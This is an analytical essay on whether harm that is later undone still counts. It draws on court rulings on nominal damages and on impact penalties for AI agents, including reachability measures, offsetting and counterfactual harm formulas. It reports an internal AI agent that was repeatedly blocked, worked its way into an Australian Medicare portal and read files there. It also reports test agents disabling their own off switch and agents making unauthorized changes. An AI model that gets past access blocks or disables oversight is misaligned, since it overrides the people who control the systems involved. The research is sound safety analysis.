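In *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by six to three that the government had falsely imprisoned two foreign nationals, even though they would also have been detained under its published policy. The government had detained the men after their prison sentences, pending deportation. Officials had used a secret policy of refusing release in nearly every case, which contradicted the published one. The court awarded each man £1 because they had lost nothing as a result.

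*Lumba* has the same structure as the case of the timer that would have locked the resident's door if the agent had not, because the counterfactual loss is zero in both. The majority treated what would have happened otherwise as relevant to the amount of damages but not to whether the government was liable. Three of the judges would have awarded more than £1 to mark the importance of the right.

The excuse also has limits. According to Weightmans' *Detention damages*, the court later confirmed that damages are nominal only if officials could have detained the person lawfully under the rules that existed, not hypothetical ones. Likewise, the operator of a building agent couldn't reduce what the landlord owes by pointing out that a better-drafted lease would have allowed the lock.

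The U.S. Supreme Court's *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) deals with a violation that officials had stopped and wouldn't repeat. Campus officers at a public college in Georgia twice stopped Chike Uzuegbunam from talking to students about his religion. The second time, he had a permit and was standing in a designated speech zone. After he sued, the college dropped the policies and argued that there was nothing left to decide, which is close to a legal version of the sufficiency claim. The justices disagreed, eight to one, and held that even a single dollar can partly redress a completed violation, whether or not the victim proves any further loss. Otherwise, they noted, courts would protect small financial claims better than important rights that are hard to value.

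Uzuegbunam's case did leave a trace, since he had lost the chance to speak. The court left open whether a second student, who had decided to keep quiet after seeing what happened to Uzuegbunam, could bring a claim. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, feared that anyone who asked for a dollar could now make judges rule on a dispute that was over.

Three months later, the same court took a stricter view of what counts as an injury. TransUnion, a credit agency, had flagged people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because they shared a first and last name with someone on it. A class of 8,185 people sued. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, but the other 6,332 files had stayed inside the company during the period in question. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that only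 the 1,853 could sue over the false alerts, on the principle "No concrete harm, no standing." The majority compared the files that stayed inside the company to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) quotes part of this comparison.

This ruling gives the sufficiency claim some support, because more than three-quarters of the class had no claim in federal court over a false label that nobody outside the company saw and that the company could delete. But standing is a rule about which disputes federal judges may hear, and the majority based it on the separation of powers. They didn't hold that TransUnion had treated the 6,332 people in that group properly. They also asked whether a claimed harm resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized. Courts have long recognized trespass, so the owner of the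 bed could probably still sue.

If a violation costs only a dollar, though, a company could treat the dollar as a fee. In 1993 a Wisconsin couple, the Jacques, refused to let Steenberg Homes haul a mobile home across their snow-covered field. The company plowed a path and hauled it across anyway. A jury awarded one dollar for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the state's supreme court upheld both, partly because a dollar would deter nobody. The judges in *Lumba*, by contrast, unanimously refused to award punitive damages.

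### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk AI systems. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider, among other criteria, how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcome with the available technical means. But outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

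Taken literally, the article puts a rash that clears up overnight in the same category as a lost limb. It is more likely a rule about which arguments the Commission may accept, so that a company can't keep its product off the list by promising to correct any violation of people's rights afterwards. The article rejects the inference that a system is low-risk because its harms can be undone, but only for the purpose of classifying types of system. It doesn't settle whether an agent has wronged a particular person, or whether locking in someone who never notices counts as an adverse impact on her right to liberty.

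### Reading and the Medicare breach

The cases of the sleeper's door and the borrowed bed are unusual because nobody learns anything in them. If the intruder also reads the diary on your bedside table and puts it back open at the same page, your room is as you left it, but he now knows what you wrote. Putting the diary back doesn't undo that, which is why Waghmare and Sufi class disclosure as irreversible.

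An incident in June 2026 involved both kinds of intrusion and shows how officials judge one that did little damage. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent was repeatedly blocked but "didn't accept no for an answer" and found a way into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. According to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs the portal, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

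Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both remarks can be true if an act can be wrong without doing much harm. Albanese's complaint about the blocks is roughly the same as Ripstein's, since the agency had the authority to decide who could enter its server and the agent entered without permission.

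But the officials had other reasons to object. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12 but didn't tell the agency until September 10, when it wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Both men condemned the delay, and they were presumably also worried about what the next agent might access. So their reaction doesn't prove that they would have minded a harmless entry.

The breach also created work for other people. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of agent runs, and the agency's analysts then worked overnight to investigate. Establishing that an intrusion left little behind can take far more work than the intrusion itself. If nobody does that work, the people affected have to rely on the intruder's account. The Australian government now plans to make companies report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,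 create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Reporting would help because victims can't complain about a wrong they never hear of, a problem peculiar to wrongs that leave no trace.

Of the agent's actions in the portal, only leaving the test file is easy to undo, because someone can delete it. Reading files is harder to undo, though the lasting effect may be close to nothing if they held only medical statistics that the government might have published anyway. But server settings could help a later attacker, so the agency has to protect itself as if someone still had them.

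An operator might be able to make an AI agent unread a file, which a person can't do, by erasing the agent's working memory and leaving the model itself unchanged. This would work only if the operator found every copy, including logs, backups and any training data made from the run, and nobody had acted on the contents in the meantime. The agency couldn't check any of this from outside. The German electronics store in the EU ruling was in a better position, because it was clear that the other customer hadn't looked.

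## What AI side-effect penalties count when a change is reversed

People can't complain about a change they never hear of, so it would help if the building agent had its own reason to leave the sleeper's door alone. Designers can supply one with an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward whenever it changes its surroundings, whether or not anyone notices. How much reward the agent still loses after putting everything back depends on choices in the formula, each of which amounts to a view about harm even though it looks purely technical.

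The formula that separates these choices most clearly comes from Krakovna and colleagues, who published it in 2018 and revised it in 2019. They tested it in tiny simulated worlds. Those tests are now of historical interest, but the same choices come up again in penalties for today's language-model agents.

### The parts of a penalty

At each step the agent takes an action a_t in a state s_t, arrives in the state s_{t+1}, and receives

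r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose the agent gains 1 unit of reward by breaking a vase and 50 by making an omelette, and β · d is 10 in both cases. The agent will walk around the vase but break the eggs.

The deviation measures start from reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues define as

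R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, and a state 40 steps away has about 0.67. With γ at 1, the measure is undiscounted, so the number of steps makes no difference and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x.

They compared three deviation measures:

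- Unreachability is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline.
- Relative reachability is (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0), where S is the set of all states. It is the average amount by which states are harder to reach than they would be from the baseline.
- Attainable utility is (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′_t) − V_g(s_t)|. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed it, and it replaces the states with a set G of auxiliary goals. V_g(s) is the most that the agent could still achieve on goal g, starting from s.

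One weakness of unreachability is that it reaches its maximum of 1 once the baseline is out of reach, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking 99 more. In one test, a box blocked the agent's way. The quickest route pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck, and a longer route kept it out of the corner. Either route left the agent on the other side of the box, unable to return to the exact starting position, so the unreachability penalty was the same for both. Agents with that penalty pushed the box into the corner. Agents with either of the other two measures took the longer route, because a box in a corner puts many more states out of reach.

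The designer chooses the baseline separately:

| Baseline | What the actual state is set against | Nearest account of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began its run | Temporal comparative |
| Inaction | The state there would be now if the agent had done nothing all along | Counterfactual comparative, for the whole run |
| Stepwise inaction | The state there would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action | Counterfactual comparative, one act at a time |

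Comparing single moments would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. The stepwise version therefore projects both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compares the projections.

### Where the penalties and the accounts of harm agree

Like the temporal account, the starting-state baseline has trouble with changes the agent didn't cause. In another test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent pursued an unrelated goal. With this baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because stopping the person from eating the sushi kept the world closer to its starting state.

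In version (a) of the locked-door case, suppose the state includes both the door and the resident's pain, and the measure is discounted unreachability. At 2:00 the door is unlocked and she is in pain. While the door stays locked, the starting state is only one step away, so the penalty is 0.01 a minute. Once she has taken her medicine, the agent has no way to bring the pain back, so the penalty is 1 a minute. The agent would therefore incur a smaller total penalty by keeping her from the medicine for good. Philosophers who hold the temporal account have difficulty explaining why prolonging her pain is a harm, but this penalty goes further and would give the agent an incentive to prolong it.

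The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because she would have recovered if the agent had done nothing. But it introduces pre-emption, the standard problem for the counterfactual account. If a timer would have locked the door from 2:00 to 2:40 anyway, the door is locked in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for locking it. Krakovna and colleagues give a practical example for the stepwise baseline, in which an agent is driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, adds that measuring inaction from the start doesn't help if the agent took over a car that was already moving.

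Klocksiem and Hanna could answer the timer case by pointing out that pain is bad in itself, whatever would have happened otherwise. These formulas have no term for anything bad in itself, so a designer using them can't give that answer. All the measures based on reachability count only the loss of options. Perry's remark that the resident loses an option when the door locks is closest to this idea of loss.

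But the options in the formula belong to the agent. It can open the door in one step, so it has lost almost nothing, while the resident can't open the door at all. (*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective based on people's power instead.)

Penalties also differ in whether they count gains. Relative reachability uses a truncated difference, max(x, 0), which counts only reductions and so comes closer to measuring harm. Attainable utility uses an absolute difference, |x|, which also counts improvements and so measures change. Designers can combine either difference with any of the goals or states.

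Relative reachability also truncates the difference for each state before averaging, so a newly gained option can't cancel a lost one, just as a phone call worth 300 doesn't cancel the pro tanto harm of 40 minutes in pain. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with a penalty on lost empowerment, which measures how much control the agent has over its future overall. This penalty is closer to a measure of overall harm because gains can offset losses. An agent that destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place, for example, might have as much empowerment as before, and would then receive no penalty for the sushi.

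Neither way of handling gains is clearly safer. In a test with the inaction baseline where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents with truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled it, while those with absolute versions left it alone. But an absolute penalty also discourages unexpected benefits. Lindner and colleagues imagine the controller of a chemical plant discovering a free way to capture carbon dioxide. An absolute penalty would give the controller a reason not to use it.

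Several accounts of harm have no counterpart among these designs:

- A penalty built on the non-comparative account would need no baseline, only a list of bad states or a way to recognize them.
- Unruh's hybrid account needs the same thing for its "ill-being" condition.
- Hanser's event-based account resembles the stepwise baseline in that both register a loss at the moment it happens. But Hanser counts only the loss of basic goods, and the penalty treats the option of a locked door like any other.

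None of the formulas has a term for permission either. The agent receives the same penalty for locking in a resident whether or not she agreed to it in her lease, so no choice of baseline or measure accounts for the kind of wrong in version (d).

### The locked door in numbers

In this example, the state is only whether the door is locked or unlocked, and each step is one minute. Switching between the two takes one step, and the door stays locked for 40 steps.

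Undiscounted unreachability is zero throughout, since the agent can certainly get the door unlocked again. The agent incurs no penalty whether it locks the door for 40 minutes or 40 years, as long as it could still open the door.

With γ at 0.99, the unlocked state has a reachability of 0.99 from the locked one, so unreachability is 0.01. Under the starting-state baseline the agent pays this in each of the 40 steps, for a total of 0.40. The inaction baseline gives the same total, because the door would have stayed unlocked if the agent had done nothing. (The total the agent works with at 2:00 is about 0.33 if it also discounts later penalties at 0.99 a step.)

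The stepwise baseline gives a very different result. When the agent locks the door, it receives a penalty of 0.01 because doing nothing would have left the door unlocked. Every minute from then until 2:40, doing nothing leaves the door locked, as it already is, so the agent receives no penalty. When the agent then unlocks the door, it receives another penalty of 0.01 because doing nothing would have left the door locked.

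| Version of unreachability | Locked for 1 minute | 40 minutes | 400 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, any baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted, starting state or inaction | 0.01 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Discounted, stepwise inaction | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Relative reachability halves each discounted figure because only one of the two states becomes harder to reach. Turner's scaled version of attainable utility divides the penalty by what the agent could achieve on its goals if it did nothing. If the two goals are a locked door and an unlocked one, this gives about 0.02, as in the last row.

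The middle row is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. Unlocking the door at 2:40 stops the penalty from growing but doesn't remove the 0.40 the agent has already incurred. On the counterfactual account, the resident's loss of welfare also stops growing but isn't erased.

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty doesn't depend on how long a change lasts. Projecting the two states forward doesn't fix this, because the projection always assumes that the agent will do nothing more, whatever it actually plans. Undoing the change is also penalized as much as making it. An agent that locks the resident in and never lets her out gets a penalty of 0.01, half the penalty for locking her in and letting her out after 40 minutes.

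Increasing β doesn't fix this, because no value of β makes the agent accept a short confinement and refuse a long one under the stepwise penalty. Suppose getting the robot through is worth 1 to the agent. With β at 30, the penalty is 0.6, so the agent will lock the door for any length of time that helps the robot. If β is raised to 100, the penalty is 2 and the agent won't lock the door even for a minute. With the inaction baseline and β at 30, the agent would lock the door for at most three minutes.

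Each of these penalties gives all four versions of the afternoon the same score. The resident's losses ranged from nothing when she slept to 200 when she was in pain, but the same thing happened to the door each time. The agent would also get the same score for locking an empty flat.

Other penalties reach zero by a different route. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a function h to rise as time passes in records of an agent acting at random. States with more broken vases tend to come later, so they get higher values. The agent then pays for each increase in h:

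r_t − β · max(h(s_t) − h(s_{t−1}), 0)

Breaking 100 vases raises h about 100 times as much as breaking one, which avoids the weakness of plain unreachability. But if a change happens as readily in one direction as in the other, h stays level and the agent receives no penalty. For example, an agent pressing buttons at random would lock and unlock the door about equally often.

### Putting the vase back to break

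Krakovna and colleagues favored the stepwise baseline in 2019 to prevent what they call offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own good work to avoid further penalties.

One demonstration uses a vase on a conveyor belt, which falls off the end and breaks if nobody acts. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each run lasts 20 steps. The inaction baseline compares the result with a world in which the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps incurring a penalty. It can stop the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, where it will break.

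Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and measure and averaged the results over 20 seeds, meaning 20 repetitions with different random numbers. Without any penalty, agents scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 means a broken vase. With the inaction baseline, the results depended on the measure:

- Agents with discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability put the vase back and let it break, scoring 0.
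- So did agents with any measure that used an absolute difference, discounted or not, because rescuing the vase always counts as a change.
- Agents with discounted attainable utility and a truncated difference put it back only some of the time, probably because the training had not fully settled.
- Agents with undiscounted unreachability, or with undiscounted relative reachability and a truncated difference, left the vase safe.

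The undiscounted truncated measures worked because the agent can reverse the removal of the vase from the belt. Removing it therefore incurs no penalty, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. For the same reason, an agent with such a measure would incur no penalty for locking the resident in. With the inaction baseline, the measures that do count a temporary change gave the agent a reason to break the vase.

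No agent with the stepwise baseline put the vase back, whatever the measure. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so there is no continuing penalty to escape. (The starting-state baseline also did well here, since the vase was intact at the start.)

Krakovna later changed her mind. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she described an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock something over or burglars may get in, so the agent should close it. But once the agent has opened the door, the stepwise baseline treats an open door as the default and penalizes the agent for closing it. Krakovna concluded that some offsetting is good and that this baseline "just can't handle" it.

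The locked door reverses her example. Unlocking it at 2:40 is good offsetting, because the locked door was only a means of getting the robot through. The inaction baseline keeps penalizing the agent until it opens the door, so the agent still has a reason to repair what it did. Gardner similarly thinks the reasons behind a duty survive a breach of it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has a small reason to leave her there.

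Krakovna suggested returning to the inaction baseline and preventing bad offsetting through the task reward. In the vase test, the designer could reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact, not just once for rescuing it. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted this would work for larger tasks. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, the benefits include everything cured patients go on to do, and no designer could write a reward for all of that. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult and had no good answer.

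Lindner and colleagues raise further objections to the proposal. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task might also make it ignore harm that occurs afterwards. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward for a finished task also has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. They call offsetting "still an unsolved problem" and suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of achieving the goal from the agent's other changes. The agent should leave the consequences alone, such as the vase's survival, but may undo the other changes, such as the locked door. They acknowledge that this works only when a task has a definite goal state.

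A satisfactory rule about offsetting could get the agent to unlock the door at 2:40, but it would determine only how the episode ends. The agent would still need a measure that counts the 40 minutes spent behind the locked door.

### Which differences matter

In every calculation so far, someone had already decided what the state includes. That decision can determine whether a change counts as reversed. In Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, refilling the bucket from the pool restores "the same" state only if nobody cares about the water's exact salts or its history.

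The robot can't avoid the question by always leaving the bucket alone. Armstrong points out that almost any action has a huge and permanent effect by the standards of some possible goal, so an agent that avoided every such effect would never do anything. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when doing so is useful and nobody cares about the contents, and both conditions depend on what people value.

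In a comment on Armstrong's post, Turner denied that attainable utility faces this problem. Kicking the bucket would change how well the agent could pursue most of its auxiliary goals, so it would normally walk around the bucket. He thinks limiting impact is meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, which doesn't require the agent to know when two buckets of water are the same. Another commenter added that the penalty should reflect the cost of replacement. If the robot spills a salt mixture that is expensive to make, it sets back every goal that needs the mixture by about that cost.

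This is a reasonable answer for the industrial salts, but it doesn't help with the water from a dead husband's last bath, because that water is as good as any other for nearly every goal an agent might have. Krakovna pointed out in the same discussion that a measure that uses no information about people's preferences may give the same penalty for spilling precious water as for spilling worthless water. By 2021 she thought an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and neutral about values, although she hoped a useful one would need less information than learning human values in full.

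The chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues imagine has the same problem. If the agent is penalized for each kilogram of waste, it will choose the reaction that produces the least waste, even when that waste is toxic and another reaction would produce more waste that is harmless. Adjusting β only changes whether the plant stops or keeps running.

With a more detailed state, the penalty could differ between versions of the locked-door case, but it would rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the penalty is discounted unreachability with the inaction baseline, and the state includes where the resident is and how she feels. Her fear in (c) ends as soon as the door opens, so the baseline is one step away and the penalty is 0.01 a minute, the same as in (d), where she sleeps. In (a) she also has to fetch her medicine, so the baseline is two steps away and the penalty is about 0.02. In (b) she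 would by now be in the park. If the park is five minutes away, the baseline is six steps away and the penalty is about 0.06.

So the agent's penalty would be three times as large for the missed walk as for the pain, though by the earlier figures the pain is five times as bad for her. Discounted reachability measures how long it would take to reverse a change, and a terrible experience may be very quick to stop.

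### Averages over a very long run

Some designers have an agent maximize its average reward per step over an unlimited future instead of its total reward. This gives any episode of finite length a weight of zero. If the full penalty for an episode is C and the agent runs for T steps, the episode lowers the average by C/T, which approaches zero as T grows, however large C is. Locking the resident in once therefore doesn't lower the agent's long-run average, whether it lasts 40 minutes or 40 years.

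*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this kind of criterion for harm. The agent incurs a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and its long-run average loss must not exceed a target α. If each minute behind the door counts as a loss of 1, a single 40-minute confinement raises the average by 0.028 over one day and by less than 0.0001 over a year, and the increase approaches zero as the period lengthens.

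Repeated episodes don't disappear from the average. If the agent locks her in for 40 minutes every day, the average stays at 0.028. A target of 0.03 would permit this, since it allows about 43 minutes a day. Overman and Bayati also prove bounds that hold after a finite time, so their method limits how much harm can build up early on. They let the user choose the target, and someone can still suffer a great deal when the average is low.

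### Penalties and scores for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) observes that researchers have mostly considered the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them. Training penalties come mainly from older work on simulated worlds. Nobody can list every state of an email account, let alone calculate how reachable each one is, so newer methods keep the form of the older penalties and change what goes into them.

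Overman and Bayati adapt attainable utility by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple rules or anything else that gives an action a score. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. An overseer could give a low score to locking in someone who is in pain and a higher one to locking an empty flat, which none of the older measures could do.

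However, the comparison is still stepwise and absolute. At 2:10 the default of doing nothing leaves the door locked. If an overseer scores leaving it locked at 2 and unlocking it at 9, the agent gets a penalty of 7 for unlocking, the same as if the scores were swapped. Designers can avoid this by making the least harmful available action the default, an option that Overman and Bayati mention. Unlocking would then be the default at 2:10 and would carry no penalty. But the designer would need a measure of harm before building the penalty.

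Other recent work exempts changes that the agent could quickly reverse, even if it waits to do so. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a way to price the risks of an agent's actions, as an insurer would. Under its definition, an action has a side effect only if it changes something on an agreed list, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. The building agent could unlock the door at any moment with one command, so locking it would probably not count as a side effect, even if the agent waited 40 minutes to unlock it.

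A benchmark can have the same effect if it checks only the final state. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent passes if the final stored data contains every change the task required and none that it prohibited. One task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read without changing any other message. An agent that marked a sixth message as read and then marked it unread again would still pass. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can do a job, but a developer who used the same score as a training reward would adopt the strong form of the sufficiency claim, perhaps without noticing.

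Kovalenko and Redchych classify an agent's actions by their consequences. In their simulated office, an agent may make a change that it can correct later, such as moving a calendar event, without asking. It needs the user's confirmation for anything that deletes data, moves money or reaches other people. Sending an email needs confirmation because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. By that reasoning, locking an occupied flat would also need confirmation because it affects the person inside, even though one command undoes it.

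In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), each of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. The evaluators replay the record of the agent's actions and count any other change it made along the way as "collateral damage", so an agent that made an unauthorized change and then reversed it would still fail. Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, 15.2% of all runs included at least one unauthorized change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

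Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two messages fit the description. The agent was supposed to ask what the user meant, but in 38.8% of these runs it acted without asking. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The benchmark measures whether agents stay within their instructions and explicitly doesn't measure how much harm they do.

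Kovalenko and Redchych require permission only for changes that can't be undone, but this benchmark requires it for every change. Of these methods, it is the closest to Ripstein's view of the nap in someone else's bed. But the user gives the permission. If the landlord had told the agent to lock the third-floor doors, the locking would be on the authorized list, and the resident's refusal would not affect the score. The score also records only whether an unauthorized change happened, so a confinement of 40 seconds would score the same.

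*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that does take severity into account. It checks the whole record of a run for things nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. These usually make the run a failure, and they also lower a separate score for how the agent went about the task, by an amount that depends on their severity. The system could in principle treat the four afternoons differently if the record contained anything about the resident.

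In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with a fixed penalty for each action that breaks a rule a program can check, such as a ban on phoning people outside business hours. They designed the penalty for rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, because an agent trained only on outcomes has no reason to follow them. The penalty applies when the agent breaks the rule, so nothing the agent does later can cancel it.

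Li and Shi tested the method on a small model that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When rewarded only for outcomes, the model took an average of 3.71 harmful actions per episode, such as deleting files it should have kept. With the penalty added, the average fell to 0.66. The model rarely completed the tasks (about 12% of the time without the penalty and 10% with it, a difference within the noise). It took about three times as many productive actions with the penalty as without it, so it hadn't become passive. When they removed the reward for outcomes and kept only a penalty, agents learned to do nothing, and success fell to zero in every repetition.

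This is probably the most practical method for holding an agent to account for something it later undoes. But someone has to write the rules, and the main attraction of testing for reversibility was that designers wouldn't need a list of harms. The penalty is also the same size however long the effects last. Li and Shi advise designers to penalize only what an agent does, not what it fails to do, because agents otherwise learn that inaction is safest. Locking the door is an action, but leaving it locked for another minute is not, so under their advice the agent would be penalized once at 2:00 and not for the 40 minutes that followed.

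## Definitions of harm that keep track of what happened along the way

Li and Shi's penalty still counts after the door opens because the agent incurs it at 2:00. A penalty calculated only from the final state can't work like this. To prove this, let a history be a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and suppose the penalty is f(s_T) for some function f.

1. Let H be an afternoon on which the agent harms someone and then undoes every effect, and let H′ be an afternoon on which it leaves her alone.
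2. Since the agent undid every effect, H and H′ end in the same state.
3. The penalty is f of that state in both cases, so it is the same for H as for H′.

This holds for any f. Describing the state in more detail only means that fewer harms count as fully undone. (The proof doesn't apply to penalties that add up a charge at every step, like the one that reached 0.40 for the locked door.)

Adding people's memories to the state also creates a problem, because it can reward an agent for erasing them. Suppose f is 10 if the resident remembers being in pain and 0 if she doesn't. An agent that has hurt her can then cut its penalty from 10 to 0 by making her forget. Counting forgetting as a repair is a flaw in the measure and doesn't show that forgotten pain is harmless. A building agent probably can't alter anyone's memory, but it may be able to delete a complaint, which would have the same effect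 if its designer measures memories by the complaints on file.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual comparative account into a formula that a machine can use. An agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. Someone also chooses a default action ā for comparison, such as giving a patient no treatment. The harm is then

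h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here U is how well off the person is, y* stands for each outcome the default action might have had, and P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. The max means that an outcome adds to the harm only if it would have been better for her.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% alive, so an agent that only counts survivors has no reason to prefer either. But everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died without it, so its harm is 0. Half of the people Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues have the agent maximize utility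 minus weighted harm, U − λh, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. The agent then prefers Treatment 1 whenever λ is above zero.

They also prove that no objective based only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome is safe in every environment. If the person cares enough about outcomes, some change in the environment will lead an agent with such an objective to do needless harm, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. So a full history isn't enough either, because it records which patients died after Treatment 2 but not which of them would have lived without it.

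The formula works whether y is a final state or a history, but the harm it assigns to locking the door depends on which one the designer picks. Suppose the default action is leaving the door alone. If y is the resident's condition at 2:41, she is at +1 with or without the lock, so the harm is 0 in all four versions. If y is her total welfare from 2:00 to 2:40, then in (a) it is −160 with the lock and would have been +40 without it, so the harm is 200. The same calculation gives 40 in (b), 120 in (c) and 0 in (d).

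Richens and colleagues give their own example of a harm that is later undone. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals K dollars, and his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him K dollars. Bob ends up where he started, but they hold that the theft still harmed him. To show this, they imagine that Alice steals nothing and Eve still gives Bob the money. Bob would then have 1 + K dollars, so the harm is K. They call this path-specific harm because it excludes the theft's effects through Eve's reaction.

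I don't think this helps with the door. If we remove the locking and keep the unlocking at 2:40, the door ends up unlocked, as it actually did, so the harm at the end is still 0. Bob's case is different because an extra gift makes him richer, while unlocking an unlocked door changes nothing. But even for Bob, the harm is K whether Eve pays him back after a minute or after ten years. To count the time he went without his money, we have to include that time in the outcome.

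For agents that make many decisions in a row, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm at every step. This counts harm along the way, but the total depends on the default action at each step. In version (a), with steps of one minute, the default at 2:00 is to leave the door unlocked, so the first minute counts as 5. If the default from 2:01 on is to do nothing, the door would have stayed locked anyway, so the later minutes count as 0 and the total is 5. If the default is instead to open any door that was locked without the resident's agreement, every minute counts as 5 and the total is 200.

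### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare, d, instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if her outcome is worse than d and if taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. This is contrastive causation, which relates a pair of actions to a pair of outcomes.

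To test whether an action caused an outcome, we change the action and check whether the outcome changes, and we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. In the case of the timer that would have locked the door anyway, we can hold fixed the fact that the timer locked nothing. The door would then have stayed open without the agent's action, so the agent caused the confinement.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give the amount of harm as

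max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u(o) is the person's welfare in the actual outcome and u(o′) is her welfare in the outcome of the alternative. If there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the highest figure.

They put everything that matters about the result into a single outcome variable, and they also allow variables that refer to particular times, so a designer can score either an end state or a history. If the outcome is the resident's condition at 2:41, nothing harmed her, because she is at her ordinary level. If it is her total welfare over the 40 minutes and d is 40, the level of an ordinary afternoon, the harms are 200, 40, 120 and 0, as before. If d is 0, they are 160, 0, 80 and 0, because the lost walk no longer counts as harm.

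Someone has to justify the choice of the default, d. In one of their examples, a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the US, where waiters can expect a tip, but not in a country where they can't. By that reasoning, 40 is the better default for the resident, since people can expect to leave their own homes when they like.

The two teams have criticized each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' formula, the default action never counts as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the treatment clearly harmed him, but the formula gives a harm of 0 if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the sensible comparison here is with no treatment. That is a fair answer, but it gives a lot of power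 to whoever picks the comparison. For example, an operator whose default was to lock the corridor's doors during deliveries could report zero harm for every afternoon.

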